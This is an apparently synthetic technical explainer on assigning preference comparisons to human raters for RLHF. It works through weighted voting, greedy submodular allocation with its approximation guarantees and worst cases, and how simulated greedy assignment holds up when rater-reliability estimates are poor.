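# Assigning human feedback to raters by estimated reliability: does greedy submodular allocation survive poor estimates?

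## The allocation problem in preference-data collection

Companies that build language models pay people, called raters (or workers in crowdsourcing research), to compare pairs of model responses and say which is better. Engineers then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Some raters read carefully and know the subject, while others guess. Each rater has limited time and every rating costs money, so whoever collects the data has to decide which rater judges which comparison, usually with only rough estimates of who is reliable. Computer scientists have a simple algorithm with a proven guarantee for this decision, but they disagree about how useful the guarantee is when those estimates are wrong.

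### From comparisons to a trained model

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name breaks into three steps. Engineers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

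In the middle step, a rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks a preference on a scale, for example a five-point one from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the centre. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties, but the engineers reduced each answer to A or B before training. Engineers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

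The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard link between scores and choices, the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

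Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. In the last step, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to raise its scores while a penalty keeps it close to where it started. Wrong labels can do damage well beyond their own comparisons, because they distort the scores and the optimiser tends to find the responses whose scores are too high.

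### What people still rate

When RLHF began, people supplied all of this feedback. AI judges now supply much of it, mainly because of price. Lambert puts a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgement at less than a cent. Models now write most of the example answers for instruction training and do much of the scoring in evaluations. Whether AI can replace people is less settled for preference data. Academic work finds that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. People are also still needed to establish ground truth and for tasks at the edge of what models can do. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse.

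Many pipelines combine human and language-model labels. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had a language model label a whole dataset, then sent people only the comparisons it had probably got wrong. This matched full human annotation with 6–7% of the human effort. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people verify a "gold" set that guides a language model's labelling of further data, and the large-scale stage that follows needs no people. If this trend continues, human ratings will make up a smaller share of each dataset and will go to harder comparisons. Good and bad raters probably differ most on those comparisons, so the choice of rater would matter more for each rating.

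Teams often buy these ratings from specialist vendors. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, that delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks, with the buyer expecting to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Batch delivery makes it possible to change who rates what partway through. The raters' reliability is harder to learn from published work. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most of the major RLHF papers give no statistics on how often their raters agreed, so readers have to assume that the raters were reliable enough.

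### Comparisons, raters, capacity and budget

Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2016), in *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems*, gave the allocation problem a clean form for crowdsourcing, and it carries over to preference data with only a change of names. There are T comparisons and W raters. An allocation is a set of pairs (t, w), where each pair means that rater w judges comparison t. The collector works under these limits:

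- no rater judges the same comparison twice;
- rater w judges at most r_w comparisons, which is that rater's capacity;
- the whole allocation contains at most C ratings, which is the budget.

Every rating costs the same, whoever gives it. Within these limits, the collector wants the allocation that maximizes some objective, such as the average probability that the final label is right.

Trying every allocation is impractical, because 100 comparisons and 300 raters make 30,000 possible pairs, and an allocation can include or exclude each one. Tarable and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best allocation. Researchers are therefore interested in algorithms that provably get close to the best one.

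Choosing raters is difficult because each one can rate only a limited number of comparisons. One pool that Tarable and colleagues simulated has 30 raters who are wrong 10% of the time, 120 who are wrong 20% of the time and 150 who are wrong half the time. Each rater can take 20 comparisons, so the best 30 can supply 600 ratings, or six for each of 100 comparisons. A seventh rating for each would have to come from less reliable raters. If comparisons also differ in difficulty, or raters in expertise, the collector must decide which comparisons to assign to the best raters.

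### A rater as an error probability

The simplest model of a rater has one parameter, the error probability p_w, which is the chance that rater w's answer differs from the reference answer. Each rater errs independently of the others, and a rater's reliability is 1 − p_w. A rater with a p_w of 0 is always right. One with a p_w of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and crowdsourcing researchers call such a rater a spammer, whether the cause is laziness or honest confusion. The model leaves out values above 0.5 because a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided the collector knows to reverse the answers.

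This assumes that each comparison has a reference answer, though *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats much disagreement over preferences as a difference in values rather than error. The standard model usually also assumes that either response is equally likely to be the better one, which a collector can arrange by shuffling the order in which the two appear. It is harder to ensure that raters make errors independently, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call the model's only truly restrictive assumption. If several raters unduly favor long responses, they will make the same mistakes, and hiring more people with that bias adds little.

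### Majority voting and the log-odds weighted vote

When several raters judge one comparison, the collector needs an aggregation rule to turn their answers into a label. Majority voting chooses the more common answer and breaks ties at random. It works well when raters are similar. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. Each extra pair of raters reduces the error rate by less than the previous pair.

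Majority voting does badly when a few good raters sit among many poor ones, because it gives them all the same say. If the collector knows the error probabilities, there is a better rule. Give each answer the weight

log((1 − p)/p),

add up the weights on each side, and pick the heavier side. Under the assumptions above, Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors. The formula is Bayes' rule in disguise. An answer of "A" from a rater with error probability p multiplies the odds in favour of A by (1 − p)/p, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

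Suppose Ana has an error probability of 0.1 and votes for response A, while Ben and Carl, at 0.3 each, vote for B. B wins the majority vote. Ana's weight is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, while Ben and Carl each have a weight of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, for a total of 1.69, so A wins the weighted vote. Calculating the probabilities directly gives the same result. If A is the better response, the chance of seeing these three votes is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.081/0.130, or about 62%.

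Ben and Carl can never outvote Ana, even when they agree, so the trio's label is always hers. It is wrong 10% of the time, against 13.2% for a majority vote among the three. The collector can use Ben's and Carl's ratings to judge how confident to be in the label, but the ratings never change it, and the money might have been better spent on another comparison. Adding a third rater like them could change the label, since three such weights add up to 2.54, more than Ana's.

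Berend and Kontorovich show that the error of the log-odds vote is small exactly when the sum of (0.5 − p) × log((1 − p)/p) over the raters is large. If this sum is Φ, the probability of a wrong label is at most e^(−Φ/2).

| Error probability p | Weight in the vote | Contribution to Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.94 | 1.32 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
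| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure one rater at 0.1 is worth about five at 0.3, and a spammer is worth nothing at any price.

Instead of combining answers by vote, a collector can train the reward model on each answer as a separate data point. The standard fit then counts all answers equally, much as a majority vote does. Liu and colleagues describe a variant that adds a rater-specific number β to the Bradley-Terry formula, giving σ(β(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). A rater with β near zero chooses almost at random, and that rater's answers have little effect on the fit. This variant weights raters within the reward model, but someone still has to know or estimate each rater's β.

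### Two uses for one estimate

A collector can use reliability estimates when choosing who rates what, and again when weighing the answers afterwards. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) separates the two steps, classifying assignment as a method used during collection and aggregation as one used after it. A team can use the estimates in either step without using them in the other. It can pick raters by estimated reliability and then take a simple majority, or it can use uniform allocation, which assigns comparisons at random in equal loads, and weigh the answers later.

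Before collection starts, the collector can judge raters only by their past work, such as approval rates from earlier jobs or scores on test questions with known answers. Once the answers are in, the pattern of agreement among raters also helps show who is reliable. A mistake in assigning work is harder to correct than a mistake in weighting answers, because a team can recompute a weighted vote but cannot recover the money it paid a spammer.

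The same error in estimated reliability can also do more harm when weighting votes than when choosing raters. Suppose the collector estimates Ana's error probability at 0.2 when it is really 0.1. Ana still ranks ahead of Ben and Carl, so a collector choosing one of the three would still choose correctly. In the weighted vote, however, Ana's weight drops from 2.20 to 1.39. Ben and Carl now win whenever they agree, so the weighted vote becomes an ordinary majority vote with its 13.2% error. Similarly, Tarable and colleagues found in simulations that very inaccurate estimates still improved the assignment a great deal, while the log-odds vote deteriorated quickly.

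Small samples make the voting problem worse. A rater with a true error probability of 0.2 will answer five out of five test questions correctly about a third of the time. The estimated error probability is then zero, the weight log(1/0) is infinite, and this rater overrules everybody else. Berend and Kontorovich discuss such infinite weights and prove more generally that when reliabilities must be estimated from past answers, no single voting rule is best for all their possible values. Estimation errors also harm allocation when they are large enough to change the ranking of raters. Comparisons then go to the wrong people, and a better voting rule cannot replace the good answers that were never collected.

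What should a collector do, then, when the estimates are poor? There are four main views.

- Rough estimates are enough, because even inaccurate ones pick better raters than chance does, and the collector need only take care over how to weigh the answers.
- Errors in the objective void the guarantee, because the greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the pair with the largest gain, secures at least half the best possible value only for the objective it computes, and wrong reliabilities make that a different objective from the one the collector cares about.
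- Reliability should come afterwards, from joint inference, which estimates the labels and the raters' reliabilities together from all the answers to comparisons assigned at random.
- Reliability should come during collection, with early answers improving the estimates that decide who rates the later comparisons.

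## What the greedy algorithm guarantees when reliabilities are known

If the collector knows every rater's error probability exactly, and capacities and a budget are the only limits, the greedy algorithm achieves at least half the best possible value. This guaranteed fraction is called its approximation ratio. The proof relies on one property of the objective and one of the limits on who can rate what.

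From here on, a rater's error probability can differ between comparisons, because someone who reads Python well may know nothing about tax law. We write p_tw for the probability that rater w gets comparison t wrong.

### Diminishing returns

The objective f gives a number to every set of rater-comparison pairs, starting from f(∅) = 0 for the empty set. Adding a pair e to a set S produces the gain

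f(e | S) = f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S).

The objective is monotone if no gain is negative, so an extra rating never makes an allocation worse. It is submodular if gains never grow as the set grows: f(e | S) ≥ f(e | T) whenever T contains everything in S and e is not in T. A simple example is the number of comparisons with at least one rating. The first rating of a comparison adds one to the count, and later ratings add nothing.

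### Capacities and a budget form one matroid

A family of permitted sets is a matroid if it includes the empty set and follows two rules. The first is that every subset of a permitted set is also permitted. The second is that if one permitted set is larger than another, it contains an element, not in the smaller one, that can be added to the smaller one to give another permitted set. The second rule implies that all allocations with no room left contain the same number of pairs, so when an algorithm adds one pair at a time, its early choices cannot reduce the number of pairs it ends with.

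Rater capacities alone form a matroid, because they group the pairs by rater and allow at most r_w from rater w's group. Rajaraman and Vaze (2018) define this as a partition matroid in *Submodular Maximization Under A Matroid Constraint*. Two matroid constraints imposed together do not usually form a matroid, but adding a limit on total size to a matroid still gives a matroid. Feldman and Ward (2026), in *Submodular Maximization over a Matroid k-Intersection*, list this operation, called truncation, among the standard ways to make a new matroid from an old one.

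Tarable and colleagues prove this directly for raters. If G and H are permitted allocations and G has more pairs, then some rater w must have more pairs in G than in H, so G contains a pair (t, w) that H lacks. Adding that pair to H gives w no more work than in G, which was within capacity, and makes H no larger than G, which was within budget. The second rule therefore holds.

A collector may also want to cap the number of ratings per comparison, say at three. Conference organisers face the same kind of limits when they assign reviewers to papers. In Payan and Zick's *I Will Have Order!* (2021), each reviewer has a maximum load and each paper a maximum number of reviewers. The cap forms its own partition matroid, with the pairs grouped by comparison, but the rater limits and the cap together do not generally form a single matroid, so the collector has two matroids to satisfy. Suppose Ana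 and Ben can rate one comparison each, and each comparison can take one rating. "Ana on 1, Ben on 2" and "Ben on 1" are both permitted allocations. In a matroid, at least one pair from the larger allocation could be added to the smaller one. Here neither can, because comparison 1 already has its rating and Ben has no capacity left.

### The theorem and its proof

The greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the pair with the largest gain among those the limits still allow, and stops when no more pairs fit. Fisher, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) proved that for a monotone submodular objective under m matroid constraints, the result has at least 1/(m + 1) of the best possible value. This guarantee is 1/2 for capacities with a budget, and 1/3 if the collector also sets a cap per comparison.

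The proof for one matroid is short. Let g₁, …, g_k be the pairs in the order the greedy algorithm chooses them, G_i the set of the first i pairs, and G the whole greedy allocation. Let O be an optimal allocation. Adding feasible pairs to O cannot lower its value, so assume that O also has k pairs.

First, match each greedy choice with a pair from O that was available at the same moment. This is easiest backwards. G_{k−1} has one pair fewer than O, so by the second matroid rule some pair in O fits into G_{k−1}. Call it o_k and set it aside. Now k − 1 pairs of O remain, one more than in G_{k−2}, and the same rule supplies o_{k−1}. Continue down to o₁. (Buchbinder, Feldman and Garg (2018), in *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid*, use a stronger matching, in which the collector can swap a pair for its partner in the complete allocation and still respect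 the limits.)

The algorithm chose g_i when it could have chosen o_i, so

f(g_i | G_{i−1}) ≥ f(o_i | G_{i−1}).

By diminishing returns, o_i would add no more than this to a larger set:

f(o_i | G_{i−1}) ≥ f(o_i | G ∪ {o₁, …, o_{i−1}}).

Chain the two inequalities and add them up over all k steps. The greedy gains on the left sum to f(G). The terms on the right sum to the total gain from adding O to the finished greedy allocation, which is f(G ∪ O) − f(G). Since f is monotone, f(G ∪ O) is at least f(O), and so

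f(G) ≥ f(O) − f(G), or f(G) ≥ f(O)/2.

Every pair the greedy algorithm missed was available when it chose another pair at least as valuable, so the missed value cannot exceed the value collected.

With m matroids, each choice can rule out up to m pairs of O instead of one. To assign comparison 1 to Ana, for example, the collector might have to drop another of Ana's comparisons and another of comparison 1's ratings. *Greed is Still Good* (2018) shows that after j steps, the limits block at most jm pairs of the best allocation. The missed value is then at most m times the collected value, so greedy collects at least 1/(m + 1) of the best allocation's value. A sharper analysis could not improve this bound in general, because *Non-monotone submodular maximization under matroid and knapsack constraints* (2009) constructs examples with m partition matroids in which greedy does no better.

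The 1/2 guarantee also holds when raters arrive at different times, as they often do in practice. Rajaraman and Vaze note that it applies when items arrive one by one and the algorithm must irrevocably assign each to a recipient. Here the items are raters' slots and the recipients are comparisons. A collector who assigns each arriving rater to the comparisons that gain most keeps the guarantee, as long as capacities, not the total budget, limit the allocation.

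### Information as the objective

The greedy algorithm's guarantees require a submodular objective. Tarable and colleagues consider several objectives, including the average and the worst label error across comparisons, but they prove submodularity only for mutual information, which measures how much the raters' answers reduce uncertainty about the correct labels.

The unit is the bit. If A and B are equally likely to be the better response, the collector starts with one bit of uncertainty. More generally, a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p has uncertainty, or entropy,

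H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The information from each comparison is one bit minus the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the answers, and the information in an allocation is the sum over all comparisons. A single rater with error probability p provides 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy function.

| Error probability p | Information from one rater (bits) |
|---|---|
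| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

Several raters on the same comparison together supply less information than the sum of what each supplies alone. Two raters with error rates of 0.2 supply 0.46 bits together and three supply 0.59, so one rater with an error rate of 0.1 supplies more than two of them but less than three.

The proof that information is submodular comes down to one formula. Suppose the raters in S have already judged a comparison with correct label τ, and rater w now judges it too. The gain is

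H(w's answer | answers from S) − H(w's answer | τ, answers from S).

Here H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X for someone who knows Y. The first term measures how hard it is to predict w's answer from the others, and the second measures how hard it would be if the correct label were also known. If raters err independently, the other answers don't help once the label is known, so the second term is H(p_w), the noise in w's own judgement, whatever S contains. The first term never rises as S grows, because knowing more answers never makes the next one harder to predict on average. The gain therefore never rises as S grows, which is submodularity. The first term is also never smaller than the second, so the gain is never negative. Summing over comparisons preserves both properties.

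For two raters with error rates of 0.2, the first rater's answer is equally likely to be either label, so the gain is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The second rater agrees with the first 68% of the time, so the entropy of the second answer given the first is 0.90 bits, and the gain falls to 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 bits.

Suppose Ana has an error rate of 0.1, Ben and Carl each have an error rate of 0.3, and each can rate one of two comparisons. The greedy algorithm first assigns Ana to comparison 1, where her rating adds 0.53 bits. Ben would add only 0.04 bits there but adds 0.12 on comparison 2, so the algorithm assigns him to comparison 2. It assigns Carl there too, because he adds 0.10 bits even after Ben's rating. The total is 0.75 bits, the best possible in this case.

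Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove the same submodularity result for any observations that are independent given the quantity of interest. They also show that it can fail without this independence, using the example of two fair coin tosses, where seeing one toss gives no information about whether the two match, but seeing both determines the answer.

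Something similar can happen with raters who share a bias toward long answers. Suppose length is unrelated to quality, and Dev always picks the longer response. Dev's answers alone give no information about quality. Eve judges quality correctly, except that when the worse response is longer, Eve picks it half the time. If Eve picks the shorter response, it is certainly the better one, and Dev's answer shows which response is shorter. Dev's answer therefore adds about 0.12 bits when combined with Eve's. Because it adds more with Eve's answer than without it, returns are increasing and the theorem no longer applies. The opposite mistake is probably more common. When two raters share a bias, a formula that assumes independence overestimates how much information the second adds.

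### Better ratios and their price

There are several ways to improve on the guarantee of one half. If the only limit is a budget, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) showed in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that greedy reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best value. With a budget of L pairs, every pair in the best allocation stays available throughout. At each step, at least one of them would close at least 1/L of the remaining gap to the best value, and greedy picks a pair that closes at least as much. After L steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/L)^L of its original size, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

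For information under a general size limit, Krause and Guestrin prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the optimum unless P = NP. Their hard cases use observations that each reveal several unknowns, but a rating concerns a single comparison. If raters had unlimited capacity, greedy would be exactly optimal for this problem, because it would give each comparison its most reliable raters first, and each further rating would add less than the one before, both because of diminishing returns and because the next rater is no more reliable. The difficulty comes from capacity limits, since a good rater placed on one comparison may be unavailable for another.

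With capacities, more elaborate algorithms still reach 1 − 1/e. The best known is continuous greedy, by Călinescu, Chekuri, Pál and Vondrák. It gives every pair a fractional share, gradually raises the shares in the direction that improves the objective fastest, and then rounds them to an actual allocation. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) still describes 1 − 1/e as the optimal ratio.

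Reaching 1 − 1/e takes more computation than greedy does. Tarable and colleagues estimate that one method takes on the order of (TW)⁸ operations for T comparisons and W raters, each involving an evaluation of the objective, against T²W for greedy. For 100 comparisons and 300 raters, that is nearly 10³⁶ operations against 3 million. Filmus and Ward (2013), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, get within a small margin of the same ratio by starting from a greedy solution and swapping pairs one at a time. Their method takes far less computation, but its running time still grows with the fourth power of the number of ratings. Both approaches use randomness. Forty years after the original theorem, Buchbinder and colleagues found the first deterministic algorithm to beat greedy's 1/2, with a guarantee of 0.5008.

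If each comparison gets at most one rating, ratings never overlap, and the total information is the sum of the information from each rating. Feldman and Ward point out that classical algorithms maximise a sum exactly under two matroid constraints, so a collector who buys single ratings and knows the reliabilities should use one of those instead of the greedy algorithm.

Another approach uses curvature, c, which measures how far a particular objective is from a plain sum. Curvature is one minus the smallest ratio, over all pairs, of a pair's gain when added to the least favourable set to its gain on its own. A plain sum has c = 0, and c = 1 means that some pair can lose all its value. Rajaraman and Vaze cite a 1984 result by Conforti and Cornuéjols that greedy reaches at least 1/(1 + c) of the optimal value under one matroid constraint.

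With only two raters in the pool, both at 0.2, the second rating of a comparison keeps 66% of its stand-alone value, so c = 0.34 and the guarantee rises to 74%. With four such raters, c = 0.65 and the guarantee is 61%. In a pool of hundreds, the last rater to judge a comparison would add almost nothing, so c is close to 1 and the guarantee falls back to about one half. The definition of c includes this case even though no sensible allocation would put hundreds of raters on one comparison.

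Rajaraman and Vaze improve the bound further when greedy's choice clearly beats the runner-up at every step. This is unlikely to help with preference data, because a rater who is equally good at two unrated comparisons produces a tie. They also observe that in practice greedy usually does much better than its worst case and sometimes comes close to the optimum.

### A case where greedy gets exactly half

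The worst case can occur with only two raters and two comparisons. Rater A is perfect on both. Rater B is perfect on comparison 1 and guesses on comparison 2. Each rater can judge only one comparison.

| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Rater B | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Three rater-comparison pairs tie for the largest first gain, and the greedy algorithm may choose to assign A to comparison 1. B then adds nothing, because the label on comparison 1 is already certain and B can only guess on comparison 2. The total is 1 bit, while assigning B to comparison 1 and A to comparison 2 would have yielded 2 bits.

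A different tie-breaking rule would fix this example, but the same problem can occur without a tie. If A has an error probability of 0.001 on comparison 2 and B has the same on comparison 1, assigning A to comparison 1 is strictly the best first choice, and greedy ends with 1 bit out of a possible 1.98.

The greedy algorithm erred by assigning a versatile rater to a comparison that a specialist could have handled. If B were equally good at both comparisons, greedy would have assigned B to comparison 2 and lost nothing. Payan and Zick describe the same problem in conference reviewing, where a paper that two reviewers could handle equally well may, if assigned first, get the only reviewer suited to another paper. For preference data, the risk is greatest when a few people can judge many kinds of prompt and the rest can judge only one.

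### Label error has no such guarantee

Collectors care more about wrong labels than about bits of information, and adding raters does not reduce label error by a steadily shrinking amount. Suppose raters at 0.2 judge one comparison and the collector uses the best voting rule, which for equal raters is a simple majority.

| Raters | Label error | Fall in error | Information (bits) | Gain in information |
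|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The second rater can agree with the first or produce a tie, and neither outcome makes the label more accurate on average. The third rater can break a tie, so a rating that adds nothing as the second adds 9.6 percentage points of accuracy as the third. The theorem does not apply because the gain has grown. Information rises even at the second rating because it also reflects how much reason the collector has to trust the label, which is greater after two matching answers than after a split.

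With a simple majority vote and raters of unequal reliability, label accuracy is not even monotone, because adding Ben and Carl to Ana lowers it.

Krause and Guestrin's *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) has a starker example, which resembles collecting comparisons and discarding the doubtful ones. A correct label scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and discarding the comparison scores 0. One rating that is right 75% of the time has a value of 0, because the expected gain of 0.75 equals the expected loss. Two such ratings have a value of 0.375, because the collector can keep the label when they agree and discard it when they don't.

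Greedy can do badly here. Suppose the budget covers two ratings, and two other comparisons each have a single rater who is right 76% of the time, while everyone else guesses on them. Each of those two raters' ratings adds 0.04 immediately, so greedy takes both for a total of 0.08, about a fifth of what two ratings on the first comparison would have added. As the 76% approaches 75%, that fraction approaches zero.

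A collector can still use the greedy algorithm to maximize information, and this will often reduce label error too, but the guarantee does not extend to label error. In the example with raters A and B, the best allocation gets both labels right. Greedy's allocation, with half the information, gets one right and guesses the other, for an average error of 25%. Another allocation with the same total of 1 bit could have an average error of only 11%, if each comparison gets a rater with an error rate of 0.11.

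The guarantee relates even less directly to the quality of the reward model. The objective values each comparison separately, with the same maximum of one bit, but training fits one set of scores to all of them. Some comparisons repeat what the model has already learned from similar prompts, while others would correct a score that is too high. An allocation could keep well over half the information and still lose most of the corrective comparisons.

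## The view that rough estimates are enough

The greedy algorithm's guarantee assumes that the collector knows every rater's error probability. In practice nobody does, but the most optimistic view is that this hardly matters, because assignment only has to send most of the work to the better raters. That takes much less information than knowing each rater's exact error probability. If half the pool are spammers, a crude test that catches most of them provides most of the gain from assigning work by reliability.

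The main evidence comes from simulations by Tarable, Nordio and two colleagues in Turin. They reported the first set in *The Importance of Being Earnest in Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), then repeated and extended it in a longer 2016 paper. They concluded that even "largely inaccurate estimates" of reliability greatly improve the assignment, but the simulations support this only for certain kinds of inaccuracy.

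### A pool in which half the raters guess

The first scenario has 100 comparisons and uses the pool described earlier, with 30 good raters (wrong 10% of the time), 120 fair ones (20%) and 150 spammers. The collector knows each rater's class and the average error probability of each class.

Tarable and colleagues compared uniform allocation with greedy assignment that used information as its objective. They turned the answers into labels using simple majority, the log-odds vote, and two forms of joint inference.

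Greedy assignment needed far fewer ratings to bring the label error down to 1%. The longer paper reports 6 ratings per comparison with greedy assignment and well over 20 without any knowledge of reliability. The conference paper reports 4 instead of 6 for what appears to be the same experiment.

A direct calculation gives 5 raters. At this budget, greedy allocation uses only the good raters. A majority vote of three of them is wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.86% of the time. Adding a fourth or sixth rater doesn't change the error rate. No voting rule can beat a simple majority when the raters are equally reliable, so 4 must be a mistake, and 6 is one more than necessary.

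The gap between the two methods is large whichever figure is right. A rater drawn at random from this pool is wrong 34% of the time on average. A majority of 20 such raters is still wrong about 7% of the time, and reducing the error to 1% would take around 50 raters, ten times as many as with greedy.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered much less. Once greedy had assigned the work, every rule, including simple majority, came within a factor of two of the lowest achievable error. The choice of objective did not matter much either. Tarable and colleagues also ran greedy on label error itself, for which it has no guarantee, and on an upper bound on that error. They report that both performed about as well as the information objective, which was often slightly better, but they omitted the detailed results for lack of space.

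The advantage depends on how much work the good raters can take on. With 200 comparisons instead of 100, they can supply only three ratings per comparison, and the fair raters supply the next twelve. Beyond 15 ratings per comparison, only spammers have time left, and further spending no longer reduces the error.

### Raters who differ within a class

So far, the class averages describe every rater exactly. Tarable and colleagues made them less accurate by adding a number x, between 0 and 1, that spreads out the raters' error probabilities within each class. If the class average is π, a randomly chosen rater has error probability (1 − x)π with probability 1 − 2π, and (1 − x)π + x/2 otherwise. The fair raters, with π = 0.2, therefore split into two types.

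| x | Error probability of 60% of the class | Error probability of the other 40% | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

At x = 1, the class contains only perfect raters and spammers, but the greedy algorithm still uses a 20% error rate for each of them.

Greedy assignment kept a large lead over uniform allocation even then. About one in five of the raters labeled good was a spammer, compared with two in three in the whole pool, so the class label was still a useful guide to whom to hire.

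The log-odds vote did worse than joint inference because it weighs all members of a class equally. Suppose five members of the best class judge a comparison at x = 1. With equal weights, they are wrong 0.86% of the time, as before. A collector who knew which of them were perfect would be wrong only if all five were spammers and the resulting coin toss gave the wrong answer, which happens 0.016% of the time. Joint inference can recover much of this difference by using how often raters agree with each other. At x = 1, one form of it did practically as well as a rule given every rater's true error probability.

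In this experiment, the log-odds vote had the same error rate for every x, although Tarable and colleagues summarise the results by saying that the vote quickly degrades as estimates become inaccurate. Joint inference improved, because perfect raters and spammers are easier to tell apart than two raters of similar quality.

The vote's error stays constant because the class averages are always right. Take x = 0.5 and draw one fair rater at random. There is a 60% chance of getting someone with an error probability of 0.1 and a 40% chance of someone at 0.35, so the probability of a wrong answer is

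0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.2,

exactly what the collector assumed. The same sum gives 0.2 for any x. Within one comparison, the number of wrong answers from each class therefore follows the same distribution whether the raters are all alike or half of them are guessing. Any rule that looks at one comparison at a time will make the same number of errors on average. (The errors do bunch together more, since a hidden spammer spoils up to 20 comparisons.)

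This limits what the experiment can show about allocation. The greedy algorithm here maximises a plug-in objective, which uses estimated reliabilities in place of the true ones. When the class averages are right, this objective equals the information that the answers to each comparison give about its label to a collector who knows only the raters' classes, so the half guarantee still applies. Raising x makes the estimates less accurate for individual raters, but it doesn't make the algorithm optimise the wrong objective.

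The benchmark is also lenient, because Tarable and colleagues measured how much greedy gained over random assignment, not how much it lost by not knowing the individual raters. Their all-knowing rule used the true reliabilities only to weigh answers, after greedy had assigned the work from class averages. At x = 1, the pool contains about 96 perfect raters, who can give about 1,900 ratings in total. A collector who could identify them would need only one rating per comparison and would make no mistakes. With the same budget of 100 ratings, greedy working from class averages gets 10% of the labels wrong, compared with 34% for random assignment.

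### Specialists

In two more scenarios, a rater's reliability depends on the comparison. In the milder one, half the comparisons are harder, and on those a good rater's error probability rises from 0.05 to 0.1 and a fair rater's from 0.1 to 0.2. The order of the raters by reliability is the same on both halves, and the ranking of the methods barely changed.

The more demanding scenario has specialists, with 50 comparisons about code and 50 about medicine. Forty code specialists are wrong 10% of the time on code and guess on medicine, and the reverse is true of 40 medical specialists. Another 120 generalists are wrong 25% of the time on both. (A table in the longer paper gives 20% for the generalists, but the text of both papers gives 25%.) The collector knows all of this.

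Greedy allocation assigns code comparisons to the code specialists and medical comparisons to the medical specialists. Each group can supply 800 ratings, or 16 for each comparison in its field, so the generalists get no work until the budget exceeds 16 ratings per comparison.

This division of labour sharply raised the error rate of one form of joint inference when Tarable and colleagues ran it on all 100 comparisons together, with fewer than 16 ratings per comparison. In several cases the inference did worse than a simple majority vote among randomly assigned raters. The method estimates raters' reliability by how well their answers fit a single pattern of agreement across all the answers. But no rater had worked on both subjects, so the answers contained two unconnected patterns. Fitting the stronger one gives almost no information about the raters on the other subject.

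Running the method on each subject separately solved the problem, as did raising the budget above 16, which brings in the generalists, whose answers connect the two subjects. The failure matters for this view because its advocates rely on joint inference to make up for poor estimates, and here good assignment removed the overlap that joint inference needed. A collector can avoid this by splitting the data first, but only after working out which comparisons need the same expertise, and real prompts do not fall into two neat groups. Liu and colleagues note that many models of raters in RLHF also assume that a person's expertise is the same in every context.

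The scenario also depends heavily on the collector having a separate estimate for each subject. If the collector had only one number per rater, averaged over code and medicine, the specialists would each come out at 0.3 (the average of 0.1 and 0.5) and the generalists at 0.25. Greedy would then prefer the generalists, and because they have time for 24 ratings per comparison, every specialist would sit idle. With five ratings per comparison and a simple majority, the results would be as follows.

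| Assignment | Label error |
|---|---|
| Greedy with an estimate for each subject | 0.9% |
| Greedy with one average per rater | 10.4% |
| Random | 12.6% |

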